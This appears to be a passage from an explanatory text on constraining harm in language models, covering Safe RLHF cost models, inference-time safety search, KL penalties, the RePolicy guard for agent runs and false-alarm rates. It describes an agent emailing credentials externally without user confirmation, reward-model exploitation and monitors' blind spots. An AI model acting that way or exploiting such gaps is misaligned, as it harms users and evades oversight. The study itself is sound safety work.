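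The failure set is hard to define for language models. Harm in text has no measurable threshold, unlike blood sugar, and no physical boundary, unlike a wet patch. A sentence that gives someone's home address is harmless in a novel but may be dangerous in a reply to a stalker. Omitting a single "not" can reverse a safety instruction. Researchers therefore usually define harm through human judgements and train a second model to predict them.

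### Separate judgements of help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model on such judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If answers A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the model's predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

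A 2-point lead corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

Asking annotators only which of two answers is better is ambiguous when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. If someone wants instructions for a crime, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two criteria. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

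Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference. The researchers had selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates and given them written guides with examples. The annotators still disagreed about safety in a third of cases, and a hazard model trained on their labels reflects that disagreement.

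The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model. The cost model gives more harmful answers a higher cost, C, and places the boundary between safe and harmful at zero. Its estimate of the probability that an answer is harmful is

1 / (1 + e^−C)

so a cost of 2 means 88 per cent and a cost of −2 means 12 per cent. On held-out data from all rounds of the project, a combined cost model classified 85.8 per cent of answers correctly and ranked 70.4 per cent of pairs correctly.

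### A multiplier that enforces the limit

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since this is hard to enforce for all possible answers, they limited the average cost instead. The language model maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and, as in SCARED, the training program raises the multiplier λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model meets the limit. The program divides the whole expression by 1 + λ to keep the updates stable, so at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 3 cost has three-quarters of the weight.

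A limit on the average cost has a weakness here that it lacks in most robot tasks. A robot's cost is usually zero or positive, but this cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is almost certainly harmful.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from 52,000 examples to follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. They trained it in three rounds. In each round, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then updated the language model. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added these to the training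 data.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model, Beaver-v3, gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

A language model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, like a parked robot. Alpaca-7B would have to refuse about 95 per cent of prompts at random to match Beaver-v3's rate of harmful answers. Beaver-v3 clearly did better than random refusal.

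The comparison with fixed penalties is less conclusive. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4, which judged the answers, the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, while the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable multiplier did. They tried no weight between 2 and 5, so one in that range might have done better. As with the humanoid of Mestres and colleagues, the multiplier's practical advantage may be that nobody has to search for the weight.

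The rate of 2.45 per cent also comes from prompts that the researchers chose largely to test safety, so it does not estimate how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use, where most prompts are innocuous. The method covers only single questions and answers, not conversations in which harm develops over several turns.

Later work has changed most parts of this method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier to models that process images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three further variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a low average isn't enough if a few answers are very harmful. SafeDPO reaches a similar goal through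 supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Changing the balance without retraining

All of these methods change the model's parameters, so a developer who wants a stricter limit has to retrain the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, which leaves the parameters unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text.

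A known result explains why this is possible. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. If the developer also subtracts λ times the cost, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by

e^((reward − λ × cost)/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, a probability of 60 per cent, and answer B, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, a probability of 40 per cent. With β = 1, the probability of A becomes 80 per cent at λ = 0, 36 per cent at λ = 1 and 7 per cent at λ = 2. The developer changes one number and the reference model stays as it is.

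The formula never reduces a probability to zero, so a harmful answer remains possible at any finite λ. A program also can't list every possible answer, so it has to approximate the formula or search among a few candidates.

### A safety budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a stricter limit that applies to every answer rather than to the average. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and tracks what remains of it. If z is the remaining budget and c is the cost of the next token, the new budget is

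z′ = (z − c) / γ

The division by the discount factor γ allows for the lower weight of later costs.

The program adds the remaining budget, z, to the state and replaces the task score with a very large penalty once the budget runs out. This removes the need for a multiplier. It also prevents safe text later in an answer from offsetting earlier harmful text, provided that no token has a negative cost. Dai and colleagues' cost model gives safe answers negative values, so this holds only with a version of the cost that never falls below zero.

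To generate an answer, InferenceGuard samples several blocks of tokens from the frozen model, scores them, keeps the best and continues from those. A small critic scores unfinished answers. It uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how good it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers for each training prompt. An unfinished answer passes if the critic gives it a more than even chance of staying within budget, and InferenceGuard checks the actual budget at the end. If no candidate is safe, InferenceGuard samples again, excluding tokens it has already tried at the same positions.

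Ji and colleagues found the budget tracker useless for methods that choose one token at a time, because the budget has no influence until it runs out, and by then the method can't go back. Robot filters that wait until the failure happens before acting have the same problem. A text generator that works in blocks and keeps several drafts can drop a bad one and continue with another.

### What "almost surely" covers

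The accompanying theorem states that the best policy for the modified problem, if it has a finite cost, stays within budget with probability 1. This means that if the model has some way to answer within budget, the best policy will use it. But InferenceGuard searches a limited number of candidates and doesn't compute the best policy. If half of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, the chance that eight independent samples are all unsafe is 0.4 per cent, but it rises to 92 per cent if only one answer in a hundred is safe. The search can't find safe answers that the frozen model is unable to produce, and the same limit applies to a library of frozen robot policies.

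Ji and colleagues used prompts from a safety dataset with 37,400 training and 3,400 test samples. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04 per cent of answers stayed within the cost budget of 10. With Beaver-v3, which had already gone through three rounds of safety training, all answers stayed within the budget and had the highest rewards of any method tested. Competing methods that used a multiplier had reasonable average costs but let some answers exceed the budget. One method, ARGS, stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers.

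These rates measure safety by a learned cost model from Dai and colleagues' project, not by human judgement. The same cost function also guides the search, which will therefore tend to find unsafe answers that the model wrongly assigns a low cost, along with answers that really are safe. The test counts both as safe. Beaver-v3 had also trained against cost models from that project, which makes its perfect score less surprising. A rate of 100 per cent means only that no answer exceeded the budget under this cost model. People would have to label a sample of the answers to estimate how many were harmful.

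The results of Ji and colleagues apply to users who aren't deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, because the paper leaves such attempts to future work.

### Distance from a safe reference

TRAM, which scores frozen source policies by their expected return minus a risk penalty, can also choose between language models. Chehade and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B, on prompts from the public dataset Berkeley Nectar. At each step, TRAM estimates the score a reward model would give each model's continuation. It then subtracts a penalty for the difference between that model's next-token probabilities and those of a safe reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

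Unlike in the robot tests, the penalty depends on the text so far, so a source doesn't carry a penalty for a danger that has already passed. But TRAM's theory concerns long-term occupancy, and Chehade and colleagues make clear that its guarantees don't extend to this test.

When Chehade and colleagues left out the penalty, the answers got the highest scores from the reward model, but GPT-4 preferred TRAM's answers overall in pairwise comparisons. The researchers conclude that the penalty keeps the program from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This is plausible, since a system that only maximises a learned score can find answers that score well without being good.

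A language model's divergence from a reference model doesn't measure how harmful its outputs are. Suppose the reference model begins an answer about a medicine with "Take" 90 per cent of the time and "You" 10 per cent of the time, and a source model reverses these probabilities. The divergence at that token is 1.76, although both openings are harmless. Later in the answer, the reference model gives a correct dose of 5 mg a probability of 60 per cent and a dangerous dose of 50 mg a probability of 40 per cent. A source model that always writes 50 has a divergence of only 0.92 there, so the penalty for the overdose is about half the penalty for the change of style.

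The evidence doesn't measure harm either. GPT-4 may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more accurate or more polite. Chehade and colleagues don't report how many answers were harmful, and they note that they haven't fully specified the settings for generating and judging the text. The test shows that TRAM's scoring rule can work with language models, but not that it makes their outputs safer.

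### Written policies for agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that send emails, edit files and run programs. Whether such an action is harmful often depends on local rules. Deleting a file may be fine in a personal folder but require approval on a shared server. Organisations write these rules in documents called safety policies, which are different from policies in reinforcement learning.

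*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to select the relevant policies before it judges an agent's behaviour. The guard receives a complete record of what the agent did and a list of written policies, each with a short description of its scope. It selects up to five policies, receives their full text, and then produces an explanation and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

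In one example, a user wants an agent's help setting up a colleague's access to a test database. The agent finds the login details in a configuration file and emails them to an outside address without checking with the user. RePolicy selects the written policy on external messages and classifies the run as unsafe. The policy requires clear authorisation for the recipient and explicit confirmation before anyone sends credentials.

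The guard is a model with 4 billion parameters. A larger language model generated more than 20,000 example runs, and the researchers paired each one with an applicable policy, a verdict and an explanation. They trained the guard directly on some of these examples, then on others through reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.6 for a correct verdict, 0.3 for selecting the right policy and 0.1 for a correct format, so a correct verdict based on the wrong policy could still receive 0.7. The training program shuffled the list of policies, changed their labels and added irrelevant and fake ones so that the guard could not memorise which entry to pick.

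Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which the guard retrieved the right policy from about 94.4 to 98.5 per cent. The average number of policies it retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. Since the reward required only that the right policy be among those retrieved, some of the gain may come from retrieving more policies. However, the guard picked fake policies less than 1 per cent of the time.

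### How well the guard detects unsafe runs

Jiang and colleagues tested RePolicy and 19 other systems on 7,369 recorded runs from six benchmarks. They report F1 scores with "unsafe" as the positive class. "Overall" is the average over all six benchmarks. The last row doesn't come from their tests but follows from the number of unsafe runs in each benchmark:

| System | Overall | ATBench (50% unsafe) | OpenAgentSafety (65% unsafe) | AgentHazard (100% unsafe) |
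|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePolicy | 88.2 | 99.4 | 62.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2 | 95.5 | 52.0 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 96.8 | 55.6 | 87.1 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 79.7 | 87.9 | 49.0 | 87.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 76.5 | 89.4 | 55.8 | 81.2 |
| Alarm on every run | 79.8 | 66.7 | 79.1 | 100 |

RePolicy has the best overall score of the tested systems, but a guard that raised an alarm on every run would beat 16 of RePolicy's 19 competitors. On OpenAgentSafety, such a guard would beat every system, including RePolicy. About 74 per cent of the test runs are unsafe, so guards that raise many alarms score well, and the scores give little information about false alarms. ATBench, where half the runs are safe, is more informative. RePolicy's score there implies at most about six false alarms in 500 safe runs, or 1.2 per cent. On ASSEBench, where 55 per cent of the runs are unsafe, RePolicy's score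 of 88.1 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 32 per cent.

The comparison with general-purpose models is also uneven, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 received the records but not the written policies. DynaGuard-4B had the same policies as RePolicy and scored 11.6 points lower. The best evidence that learning to select policies helps is that RePolicy scored 2.3 points lower overall (85.8) when trained without that step.

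RePolicy judges complete recordings, so in the database example it would detect the problem only after the email had arrived. To prevent the harm, a guard would have to judge unfinished runs and stop the agent before an irreversible action. Jiang and colleagues leave this to future work and advise against using RePolicy as the only protection where the stakes are high.

### Rare harms and false alarms

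In real use, harmful outputs are usually much rarer than in these benchmarks. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful outputs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million outputs:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector raises a false alarm on 9,999 of them

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94 per cent) are correct. On a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct in real use, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

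How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, checking those from a million outputs takes 168 hours and finds 95 harmful ones. If an alarm blocks the answer, 1 per cent of harmless requests fail. If it only makes the program generate another answer, as InferenceGuard does, a false alarm uses a little computing time, and the detector may be quite useful even though 99 out of 100 alarms are false. An alarm before an agent makes a payment might only trigger a request for the user's confirmation, though users who see too many of these requests may start to approve them without reading.

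A second detector can check the outputs that the first one flags. If it has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently, about 90 of the harmful outputs and 100 of the harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms are correct. But the two detectors together miss 10 per cent of harmful outputs instead of 5. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because detectors trained on similar labels will probably make many of the same mistakes.

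Estimating the rate of harm is difficult for the same reason. A developer who counted the alarms would get a rate of 1 per cent, a hundred times the true one. People need to check a sample of the alarms. They also need to check a sample of the outputs that raised no alarm, because the detector missed five harmful outputs among nearly a million others.

### Harms that nobody listed

Every method here except TRAM's distance penalty depends on someone having described or labelled the harm. Critics can object that designers will never list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an objective covering only some aspects of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. For example, Dai and colleagues designed their 14 categories for the content of answers, and none of them fits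 well when an agent accidentally deletes the only copy of a company's records.

One reply is that written policies are easy to extend. After an accident, an organisation can quickly add a rule about backups, and a guard such as RePolicy can apply it without retraining, much as a warehouse can mark a new wet patch on a map. Broad rules also cover cases that nobody imagined. For example, a rule against irreversible actions without approval applies to deleted records, mistaken payments and cancelled flights.

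*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to predict safety costs from a plain-language rule. The agent then learns, under an adjustable penalty, to keep the predicted cost within a budget. Training doesn't require the true cost, so designers don't have to program a cost function for each rule. But if the language model misinterprets the rule, the agent learns to follow the misinterpretation.

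This reply works only if a relevant rule exists. Jiang and colleagues assume that the library always contains one, and they list missing, outdated and overlapping rules as open problems. Broad rules leave fewer gaps but require more interpretation. For example, someone still has to decide whether moving a file to another server is "irreversible".

Another reply is that learned judges can recognise harms without a list. In the tests of RePolicy, GPT-5.4 had no written policies and still scored 96.8 on ATBench, compared with 66.7 for a judge that flags everything. It must have relied on a general sense of what counts as unsafe, which might also extend to new kinds of harm. However, the people who built the benchmarks also had to decide what was unsafe, so a high score shows that the judge's verdicts match theirs on harms they had thought of. It gives little information about harms that neither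 they nor the judge would recognise, such as advice that seems sensible in each conversation but does damage when millions of people follow it.

The distance penalty needs no list of harms, because it discourages any departure from behaviour that people already trust. It could therefore prevent some harms that a cost model would miss, but it also discourages harmless improvements. It does not protect against harms that the reference model itself causes.

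A list of named hazards can miss some harms, so a model may be unsafe even if no detector has raised an alarm. This is a weaker argument against naming hazards at all, because training on a single reward has the same gap. A reward model for helpfulness also reflects only what its annotators noticed, and it may even reward a harmful answer for being complete. Developers who name a hazard can at least measure how often it occurs and set a limit. To address unnamed hazards, they can combine broad written rules, a penalty for unusual behaviour and human review of random samples, and add a new category whenever reviewers find a harm that the list doesn't cover.
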